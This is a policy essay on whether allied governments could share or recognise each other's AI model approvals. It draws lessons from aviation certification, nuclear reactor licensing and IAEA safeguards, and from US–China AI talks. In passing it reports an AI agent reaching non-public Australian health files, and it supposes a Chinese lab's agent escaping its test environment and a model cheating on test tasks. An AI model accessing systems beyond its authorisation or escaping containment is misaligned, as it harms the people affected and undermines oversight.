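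Every aircraft type has a state of design, the country whose authority is responsible for supervising the design for as long as the type flies. Most commercial AI models have an obvious home country too, but the American government, which would be responsible for most of them, still tests models only by agreement with their developers. Responsibility is less clear for a model whose weights are public. If a French company retrains an American model and a Korean company adds tools to it, each of the three governments could reasonably say that another was responsible.

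Governments also need to be able to withdraw an approval. They grounded the whole Boeing 737 MAX fleet in three days because airlines had registered every aircraft. They could stop a company from offering an AI model online almost as quickly, but they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

### What AI approvals would need

None of the allies requires release approval yet, so at least two of them would have to introduce it before there was anything to recognise. They would also need several things that a simpler agreement on test results could do without:

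- **A home authority for each model**, with the legal power to inspect it, order changes and warn partners about problems after release.
- **Written rules from each partner**, so that the home authority can test a model against all of them.
- **A short list of subjects for a second look**, such as a new kind of tool or an exemption that the home authority has granted.
- **A record of who made each finding**, including any work by the developer's own staff.
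- **An emergency power to suspend a model** without waiting for the home authority, with published safety reasons.
- **Independent investigators** who examine serious incidents and publish what they find.

The partners could begin by accepting each other's approvals of small changes to models that both have already approved. Suppose Britain and the EU have both approved a model, and its developer then corrects how it handles dates in a spreadsheet. The British authority would approve the change, the EU would accept it without a separate application from the developer, and European officials would check a sample of such changes each year. If the developer instead let the model control a computer without supervision, the EU would examine that feature itself.

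Mutual recognition should extend to completely new AI models last. The FAA and EASA have worked together for decades on aircraft, which are much better understood, and each still issues its own certificate for every new airliner the other approves.

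## Why nuclear regulators share reviews but keep their own licences

Nuclear regulators share some reviews of reactor designs, but each still decides alone whether anyone may build or run a reactor. They accept much less of each other's work than aviation authorities do. Aviation authorities issue their own certificate for a partner's new airliner, but they let the partner do most of the checking.

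Nuclear regulation offers two precedents for AI, though writers on AI often treat them as one. The first is safeguards, the IAEA's checks that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The second is reactor safety, which national regulators oversee to prevent accidents. Belfield modelled his proposed International AI Agency on safeguards. But safeguards inspectors don't license reactors, so a government deciding whether to accept an ally's approval of an AI model can learn more from reactor safety.

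### How much missing material counts

Inspectors can't account for every gram of plutonium, so the IAEA has to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb from. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the current values.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
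| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The 25 kg figure includes only the uranium-235, so 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent or 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent reaches it.

The figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium come largely from a 1967 report by experts for the United Nations. They include an allowance for material lost in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, which would leave about 2 kg of the 8 kg plutonium figure for losses.

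The IAEA combines the significant quantity with a detection time, the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. The goal is about one month for separated plutonium, which a country could quickly turn into a weapon, and about a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent. The amount that could go missing without showing up in the measurements is then:

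- with one check a year, 8,000 × 0.01 = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities
- with monthly checks, 8,000 ÷ 12 × 0.01 ≈ 6.7 kg, or slightly less than one

Real safeguards are more complicated, because a thief could take a little every month and inspectors also use cameras and seals. But a smaller significant quantity requires more inspections. Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kg would roughly double the number needed. The IAEA is short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute among its members.

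Critics have long argued that the IAEA's figures are too high. NRDC, an American environmental group, did so in a letter to the head of the agency in August 1994. Five days later, a Wall Street Journal headline reported that the IAEA itself considered its plutonium figure too high. NRDC's own estimates, which appear in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, range from 1 to 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the size of the explosion and the builder's skill. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA never meant the significant quantity as a minimum for a bomb, but inspections designed to detect a loss of 8 kg may still miss a loss of 5 kg.

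Like the IAEA's significant quantity, a compute threshold is a shared number that officials use to decide where to look most closely, and governments would find it just as awkward to lower once they had planned their staff and budgets around it. But the IAEA could keep its figure for decades without making it meaningless, because the physics is fixed and a bomb design that needed 6 kg of plutonium in 1945 still needs 6 kg. The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so a threshold left unchanged for that long would be useless.

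Setting a compute threshold too high also does more damage than setting the IAEA's significant quantity too high. Countries under full safeguards must declare nearly all their nuclear material, including amounts far below a significant quantity, so the result of too high a figure is that inspectors come too seldom. With too high a compute threshold, officials may never hear of a dangerous model. Governments could reduce that risk by asking for a short notification of smaller training runs and requiring full evaluation only of large ones. Any government could also keep a stricter figure for its own developers, as the Department of Energy does for plutonium.

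### Why a reactor licence stops at the border

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves responsibility for a reactor with the country that has jurisdiction over it. Each member must have a licensing system and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The Convention doesn't require any member to accept a foreign licence.

Members review one another's work instead. Every three years each government writes a report on its safety arrangements, the others send questions, and they meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. They review a country's whole system rather than a particular reactor, and a country that does badly faces criticism but no penalty. After the Fukushima accident Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

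Liability gives governments a further reason to decide for themselves. Under the main international treaties, a reactor's operator must pay for the damage from an accident even if someone else caused it, and courts in the country where the accident happened normally hear the claims. Suppose American officials accepted a mistaken Canadian finding about a reactor in Tennessee run by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the US government owns. If the mistake led to an accident, the TVA would have to compensate the victims, and the Canadian regulator would probably owe nothing.

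A licence also covers more than a reactor's design. The regulator examines the ground under the reactor, the supply of cooling water, the emergency plans and the competence of the operator. A Canadian judgement about a site in Ontario does not answer these questions for a site in Tennessee. National laws differ too. *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too* (Wald, 2025) quotes Jeremy Bowen, an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as saying that sovereignty and different regulatory structures prevent the United States and Canada from making joint licensing decisions.

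### Sharing reviews of one design

Regulators have still tried to avoid repeating each other's technical work. In the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, which began in 2006, they compared their reviews of reactors that companies wanted to sell in several countries. In 2009, for instance, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly criticised the control systems of the EPR, a large French design, because the systems for normal operation were too closely connected to those meant to protect the reactor in an emergency. But each regulator settled the remedy with its own applicant, and Britain required a backup system that didn't use computers.

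The closest cooperation so far concerns the BWRX-300, a small reactor from the US-based manufacturer GE Vernova Hitachi. TVA wanted to build one in Tennessee and Ontario Power Generation wanted one in Ontario, so the manufacturer asked the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) to work together. CNSC and NRC's *Charter* (2022) states that it is not an international agreement and does not alter licensing decisions. Its ultimate goal is for the two regulators to review safety jointly, or to accept each other's technical conclusions where the risk allows.

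The Americans had more to teach at first, because Canada's power reactors use a different technology. Wald reports that the NRC trained Canadian staff on boiling water reactors and gave them the computer codes it uses to analyse the fuel.

The regulators' review of the reactor building is a good example of how far the sharing went. The manufacturer planned to build the walls from steel plates with concrete between them, and neither country's design codes covered this method for a containment vessel, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. NRC and CNSC's *Joint Report on GEH BWRX-300 Steel-Plate Composite Containment Vessel and Reactor Building* (2025) describes what the regulators did:

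1. In April 2023 staff from both regulators watched engineers at Purdue University put a one-third-scale wall section under simulated earthquake forces.
2. The manufacturer sent both regulators the same report on its design method.
3. They audited the report together and asked questions, and the manufacturer revised it twice.
4. Both found the method acceptable. The NRC attached limitations and conditions, while the CNSC sent comments to Ontario Power Generation and dealt with them as part of its licence application.

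The joint report binds neither regulator. It states that the CNSC had seen results from only the first of three test phases and so could not comment on the others. An AI institute that accepts a partner's work should be equally clear about which evidence it hasn't seen.

Canada licensed construction of its reactor in April 2025, according to NRC's *Collaborative Projects*. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported the American permit on 30 September 2026, almost 18 months later. Neither decision allowed a reactor to operate, and Ontario Power Generation applied for a separate operating licence in March 2026.

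### How much time they saved

The best figures come from the American review. The NRC first expected to spend 25,000 staff hours on TVA's application, but in June 2026 it cut its estimate to 16,500:

(25,000 − 16,500) ÷ 25,000 = 34 per cent

The NRC also planned to finish its safety evaluation about five months early. Its letter to TVA, *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status* (Vivanco, 2026), attributes the savings to "collaborative efforts and streamlined review processes" and doesn't mention Canada. Before the public hearing in August, the NRC announced that it was also changing its procedures to decide on such permits within 18 months. The whole review took 14 months (NRC, 2026). Canada's work probably explains some of the saving, but nobody has published a breakdown. Even 16,500 hours is about nine years of work for one person, spent on a design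 that a close partner had already licensed.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) joined the cooperation in 2024. Its February 2026 progress report, *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (ONR, 2026), says that ONR benefited from the CNSC's detailed review of the reactor's shutdown systems, among other things. World Nuclear News' *Canada-US-UK regulatory cooperation* reports that speakers at a September 2025 panel claimed sharing had cut British review time by 30 per cent. ONR didn't finish the review until three months later, and the article doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The Canadian regulator's own account, *International Collaboration* (Vary, 2026), claims greater efficiency but gives no number.

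Britain then chose a different reactor for its first small-reactor project, and ONR greatly reduced its work with the other two regulators on the BWRX-300 in 2026. AI developers, by contrast, usually sell the same model in all the allied countries at about the same time, so AI institutes' interest in a shared review would not depend on which country bought the model first.

### The British and American terms of 2025

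In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to cooperate more closely on reactor reviews. According to ONR's *Nuclear regulators renew transatlantic agreement* (2025), the regulators aim to review a reactor design within two years and license a site within one. Each will lead on particular parts of a review, and they will "mutually recognise each other's assessment", subject to appropriate checks, though each will still make its own decisions. If one has already assessed a design, the other will accept as much of that work as it can.

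Despite the word "recognise", the arrangement is closer to reliance, because each regulator can still reach a different decision. Officials are strongly expected not to repeat sound work, though. This may save a developer months, and it avoids the legal problem of making one country's regulator follow another's.

Two American reactor designs will test the arrangement. ONR was the first regulator to make a formal judgement on Holtec's SMR-300, so the NRC can now use a British assessment in its own review. TerraPower submitted its Natrium design for British review in June 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Two steps forward for U.K. advanced nuclear* (2026). The most useful evidence would be a public list of the findings each regulator accepted, checked or repeated, and the hours it spent on each.

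The IAEA has been trying since 2022 to make such cooperation possible among more countries. Regulators in its harmonisation initiative worked on sharing information, reviewing designs together before licensing, and using another regulator's completed review. In August 2026 ONR (2026) announced that the IAEA had published a toolkit of templates and methods for this work. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Documenting Leveraged Information* advises regulators to agree in advance on who may see the shared documents and what they may publish, and to obtain any export licences they need. AI institutes could copy most of these templates before agreeing on any tests.

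Five European regulators are observing ONR's assessment of a Rolls-Royce reactor. Observers learn how another regulator reaches its judgements before deciding whether to rely on them, and a similar role would suit an AI institute with little testing experience. In April 2026 the NRC and the CNSC published a comparison of their examinations for reactor operators, to help them work out whether a common examination is possible and what their laws would allow.

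### The objection that nuclear practice is too slow

Critics can reasonably object that governments regulating AI don't have this much time. Ramzi Jammal, a senior Canadian regulator, said his agency began discussing cooperation with its partners in about 2008. The first BWRX-300 licence came 17 years later. The NRC took more than 15 months, from May 2023 to August 2024, to evaluate the manufacturer's report on steel and concrete walls. A frontier model could be obsolete in that time, and a test result that lapses after six months would have needed renewing twice.

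A regulator can use a partner's review without a treaty and with hardly any new law. The American and Canadian regulators worked under a charter of a few pages, and the British and American terms are based on a memorandum between agencies. Much of the delay arose because the manufacturer was still testing and changing its reactor design. An AI evaluation takes weeks, and the evaluators can send a partner the complete records the same day.

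This answers only part of the objection. Mike King of the NRC said that technical staff were at first very cautious about trusting each other's opinions and became more comfortable as they worked together. A memorandum can't speed that up much. Reactor builders also have to wait for a permit, which gives regulators time to finish a shared review. AI developers can release a model without a permit, so a partner's findings will help before release only if the developer gives the institutes access early enough.

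### What this means for AI approvals

At the same panel in September 2025, someone asked whether a country might one day accept another's reactor licence. The American, British and Canadian officials all said that each regulator would still make its own decision. Jammal said that technical information could cross borders but "the regulatory decision stays national". These countries are close allies, and their regulators are experienced and have legal powers that most AI institutes lack. If they won't accept each other's reactor approvals, allied governments are unlikely to accept each other's approvals of frontier models soon.

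Governments might still eventually accept each other's approvals of AI systems, because some of the best reasons for separate reactor licences don't apply to models. A model has no site to inspect, and the copy that runs in Toronto is identical to the one in London. If Britain and Canada both introduced release approval, Britain could lead on testing for cyberattack risks and Canada on biological weapons risks, and each could use the other's findings in its own decision. Before either accepted the other's approval, they would have to settle who compensates a hospital in Ottawa for an attack by a model that only Britain had examined.

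## What allies can share, and whether an agreement among allies is enough

The American nuclear regulator gave its Canadian counterpart the computer codes it uses to analyse reactor fuel. An AI institute would be slower to share its most important tests, because a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may also help someone build one. But a partner can't judge a result if it sees only the score. Even if the allies solve this problem, their agreement won't bind Chinese developers, and anyone can download some of those developers' models.

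### What an evidence package gives away

The evidence package proposed earlier would mostly record details that are harmless to share, such as the model version and the number of attempts. But to check the result properly, a partner would also want the tasks, the transcripts and the prompts that worked best, and somebody has a good reason to withhold each of these.

| What a partner would want | Who might object | Reason | Possible substitute |
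|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber tasks | Defence and intelligence agencies | They may describe real weapons or weaknesses in real networks | A summary of each task, or a visit to watch the test |
| The best prompts and tools | The institute and the developer | A competitor could use them to improve its own models | The time spent and how much the score rose |
| Full transcripts | The developer and security officials | They may reveal trade secrets or contain working attack code | A sample, read at the testing institute |
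| Secret test questions | The institute that wrote them | They lose their value if a developer trains on them | Retired questions of similar difficulty |
| The unreleased model | The developer | Someone might steal it or leak the company's plans | A temporary connection, without a copy of the weights |

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge evaluations harder to cooperate on than shared protocols or research on verification. One reason is that elicitation methods can improve a model directly. The instruction to "think step by step" greatly raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models. Anyone trying to develop a dangerous ability could also use a numerical test of it to measure their progress.

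Allies have less to fear from each other than rivals such as the United States and China do. But thieves can steal a shared file from an ally's computers, and the ally may have an AI developer of its own. An American company might worry about French officials reading its transcripts because France is home to Mistral AI, even if those officials did not intend to pass anything on.

Secret questions also become less safe with every copy. Assume, for illustration, that each institute holding a set has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then:

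- with two institutes, 1 − 0.97^2 ≈ 6 per cent
- with four institutes, 1 − 0.97^4 ≈ 11 per cent
- with ten institutes, 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26 per cent

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a technical way round part of the problem, called confidential computing. Suppose Japan's institute has 300 secret hacking tasks and an American developer has an unreleased model:

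1. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test.
2. Each loads its own secret onto a chip designed to hide it from the other side.
3. The chip runs the program and releases only the final result, for example that the model solved 180 tasks.

The board warns that this probably wouldn't withstand every attack a state could mount. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. The bigger drawback for recognition is that confidential computing also hides the transcripts, so nobody could check whether the model had cheated on 40 of the 180 tasks, or whether faults in the test computers had caused some of the failures. The two sides could write checks for both into the program, but they would have to know in advance what kind of cheating to look for.

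### Five Eyes and wider groups

The United Kingdom and Canada already plan to exchange their sensitive AI reports through Five Eyes. The alliance has secure networks, staff with security clearance and decades of practice. But only four of the Network's ten members, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, belong to it. A recognition agreement that relied on Five Eyes would leave out the EU, the one member that can demand access to a frontier model to test it, and Singapore, which has led more joint tests than most members.

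Governments can share secrets outside Five Eyes. The United States, for example, has separate agreements with Japan, South Korea and the EU on protecting classified information. But under such agreements, the government that produced a secret normally decides who else may see it, so a Japanese official who received a classified American cyber test would need American consent to discuss it with a French colleague. If each pair of the Network's ten members needed its own agreement, they would need 45 agreements in total.

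The allies could instead divide the package into three levels. Every member would get the verdict, the margin of error and a list of what the testers could not do. Institutes with a security agreement would also get the methods and selected transcripts. The secret questions would stay with the institute that wrote them, where cleared visitors could read them. But members without such an agreement would have to take more on trust. A Kenyan official, for example, would accept a British result mainly because colleagues from Tokyo had visited and found it sound.

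### Twelve weeks in the Medicare case

Incident warnings should be easier to share than tests, because they needn't reveal how a model works. But in the case involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI agent reached non-public Australian files on 18 June 2026. The Australian government didn't learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later.

Australia belongs to both Five Eyes and the Network, so it had secure ways to receive a warning, but no clear right to one. It has no frontier AI statute of its own. California requires developers to report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the report goes to a Californian office. The law defines such incidents mainly as those involving death or injury, catastrophic harm, or models that deceive their developers, so it might not cover an agent that only read private files abroad. The 72-hour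 rules in New York and Illinois had not taken effect.

The 48-hour alert rule in the draft agreement applies to institutes, not companies, so it would have helped only if an institute had known about the incident. The Paris Declaration, as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, comes closer to covering such an incident, because its signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, including between companies and governments. However, they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. OpenAI signed the declaration, but Australia is not listed as a signatory.

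Under a better rule, a developer that discovered its agent had entered a country's systems would have to warn that country within 72 hours. The warning would need to give only the time of the intrusion, the system entered and the files opened, none of which is a trade secret. The deadline would do little if a developer took two months to notice the intrusion, so developers would also have to review their agents' logs.

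### States that build models and states that use them

The American and British institutes get early access to some new models, and Canada and France at least have smaller developers of their own. Most other governments get access to a model only when the public does, and they have little to offer a company in return for earlier access.

Allied countries that use the models have things that evaluators need. After an intrusion by an AI agent, for instance, the developer has the agent's transcripts and the affected country has the records of its own computers. Investigators may need both to work out what happened. These countries can also offer access to their markets and provide testers in their own languages, as Kenya and Canada did in the joint exercises.

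Smaller states worry that they will have to accept tests they did not help design. This worry is reasonable, since Singapore and Britain were the only Network members with a recorded role in designing all three joint exercises. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests. Even designers with no such motive will test what they know. Kenya would learn little from a test built around the software of American power companies if it wanted to understand attacks on the mobile payment services its economy relies on.

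Singapore's record is the best evidence that a small state can avoid this if it builds an institute early. When it joined the Call for Control, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said governments had to keep finding practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A recognition agreement could involve them by reserving a fifth of the tasks in each test for proposals from members that don't run tests themselves. The testing institute would have to run those tasks and publish their scores separately. A member could then refuse to rely on a reassuring result if the test had left out the systems that member most needed to protect.

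### Trade disputes over digital rules

Trade disputes also complicate sharing between the United States and the EU. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. That December the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a law on online platforms. Within two weeks the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral AI among them. The AI Act is a separate law, but its heaviest duties also apply mainly to American firms.

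Suppose the American institute finds that a new American model can break into hospital networks and sends its evidence to Brussels. The Commission could use the finding to open a case against the developer, which could lead to a fine of 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover. American officials might therefore decide not to share the next finding. The agreement could prevent this by limiting how governments use shared findings. The Commission could rely on the American result to order stronger safeguards, but would have to establish the facts for itself before imposing a fine. Repeating some work in a few serious cases would be better than not getting the warning.

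Trade disputes needn't stop technical cooperation. In 1999 the United States put retaliatory tariffs on European goods in disputes over bananas and hormone-treated beef. The two sides' mutual recognition agreement had come into force only months earlier, but its annex on telecommunication equipment survived. Those disputes didn't involve telecommunication equipment, though, whereas today's includes the regulation of the companies whose models the institutes test. Mutual recognition might even reduce the friction, because Washington would find it difficult to call an ally's safety order protectionist if the order rested on an American test.

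### Who has joined what

The allies have no single membership list. The table shows the ten members of the Network and the five other countries that belong to at least two of the four groups. The Call's launch signatories come from the President of the Republic of Finland, and the Paris list comes from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. For Pax Silica, the table uses the ten countries that VOA (2026) names as signatories of its November declaration.

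| Member | Network | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| EU | Yes | Yes (Commission) | | |
| France | Yes | | Yes | |
| Japan | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | | |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | | | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | | | Yes |
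| Bahrain | | Yes | Yes | |
| Finland | | Yes | Yes | |
| Netherlands | | Yes | Yes | |
| Norway | | Yes | Yes | |
| United Arab Emirates | | Yes | | Yes |

Thirty members appear on at least one of the four lists, half of them on only one, and none on all four. Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom are each on three. More leaders endorsed the Call after its launch, so that column may be missing some members.

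Those five would be the obvious founders of a recognition agreement, since all have institutes and none has refused to take part in more than one of the groups. But they have few legal powers over developers and host few of the leading ones, so they would need the EU for its legal powers and the United States for its models. The Network is the only group that includes both.

A government may stay out of an agreement without opposing it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, preferred to work on safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The G20 would also bring in China and India. Neither signed the Call at its launch, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. India belongs to only one of the four groups,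 Pax Silica, and China belongs to none.

### Models that anyone can download

The main argument for starting among allies is that it is feasible. They already have secure channels and some experience of testing together, and most of the leading developers are in one of their countries. The agreement on IT security certificates also started with a small group of countries. If the allies waited for China to join, they would have to settle the hardest questions about secrecy with the partner they trust least.

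The main argument against relying on an agreement among allies is that open-weight models make its rules easy to avoid. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. In late 2024 it estimated a gap of roughly a year, using a different method. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If a model with a dangerous ability appears in January and the allies make its developer add safeguards, someone may be able to download a model with the same ability in May. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, a risk developers acknowledged in the Paris Declaration.

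The four-month figure is an average for general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. A hostile user would also need suitable computers and some knowledge to run a large model. Still, an agreement among allies can keep a dangerous ability from hostile users only for about as long as the lag lasts.

The same lag is useful if the purpose is to know what is coming. If the British institute finds in January that an unreleased American model can take over a common type of hospital server, its partners have until about May to repair their servers before a downloadable model can do the same. They don't need China's agreement to do this or to test Chinese models. An institute can download an open-weight model without asking the developer and run it on its own computers, and a partner can repeat the test on an identical copy. Recognition might therefore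 work best for Chinese open-weight models, which the club can't regulate.

The allies would still know little about closed or unreleased Chinese models. Some of the dangers are also accidents rather than misuse. An agent from a Chinese laboratory could escape its test environment and attack a company in Seoul, just as an American one reached files in Australia. The allies would want a warning from Beijing, which an agreement among themselves wouldn't provide.

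### The American talks with China

American and Chinese officials have been discussing such warnings since September 2026. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel when they met in Washington later that week (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

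The talks then expanded to include testing. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Just before the leaders' next meeting, VOA reported that the alert mechanism was still not working and that the two sides communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

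Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought minimal safeguards would be a good thing but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

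The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This commitment goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the meeting included it. The reports also didn't mention an agreed testing method or a start date for the alert channel. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

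The rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. A day earlier, the United States and its partners had announced the Pax Silica declaration on protecting their supply chains. When asked about the declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. A recognition agreement among allies would probably draw the same complaint.

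That is a reason to choose carefully what to offer China, but it shouldn't stop the allies from starting. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised firing of a nuclear weapon. It could do so because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. For AI, the nearest equivalents might be methods for keeping an agent inside its test environment and a common definition of a serious incident. The allies could share those with Beijing while keeping their biological tests to themselves.

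Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar sequence to the UN Security Council on 23 September, ChannelNews reported. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and then building systems to evaluate models and verify promises. China is a permanent member of the Council, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in common rules that also bind its Chinese competitors. The sequence still makes sense, because governments can agree to a narrow ban without exchanging secrets, though checking compliance would be much harder.

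### Finding out what works

The allies could settle much of the argument about sharing with a trial. The British institute could prepare all three levels of the evidence package for one finished test of a cyberattack capability. Teams in Japan, Canada and the EU would each receive one level and decide, without conferring, whether to accept the result. If the team with only the summary reached the same decision as the team that had read the questions, the allies could keep most of their secrets and still recognise each other's work. The trial should include at least one result the organisers know is wrong, since a summary might make good and bad tests look alike.

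They could also measure leaks by including 20 unique questions in each partner's copy of a test. If a later model answered 18 of one partner's 20 questions correctly but only about eight of each other partner's, the first partner's questions had probably reached a developer. The partner might have lost them, or the developer might have recorded them when the partner ran the test on its servers, so investigators would have to check both possibilities.

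A drill would be enough to test how well members pass on warnings. A developer would tell its home government about an invented incident in another member's health service, and the organisers would time how long the news took to reach someone who could disconnect the affected computers. Any result under 72 hours would be a great improvement on 84 days.

Whether an agreement among allies is enough depends largely on how long open-weight models take to match the dangerous abilities of the best closed models. The institutes can measure this lag without China. Every three months they could run the same private tests on the best closed and open-weight models, and record how long after the first closed model an open one crossed each agreed limit. If hospitals needed six months to repair a weakness and the lag for cyberattacks was a year, an agreement among allies would give the public useful protection.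 If the lag was two months, the hospitals would still be exposed when the open model appeared, and the allies would have a much stronger reason to seek an agreement with China on releasing such models.

The talks with China should be judged more simply, by whether the two governments publish a written definition of a serious incident and send at least one warning through the new channel. The test for the United States and the EU will come when the Commission first restricts an American model on safety grounds. If the American institute keeps sending its findings to Brussels afterwards, the trade dispute is a smaller obstacle than it now appears.
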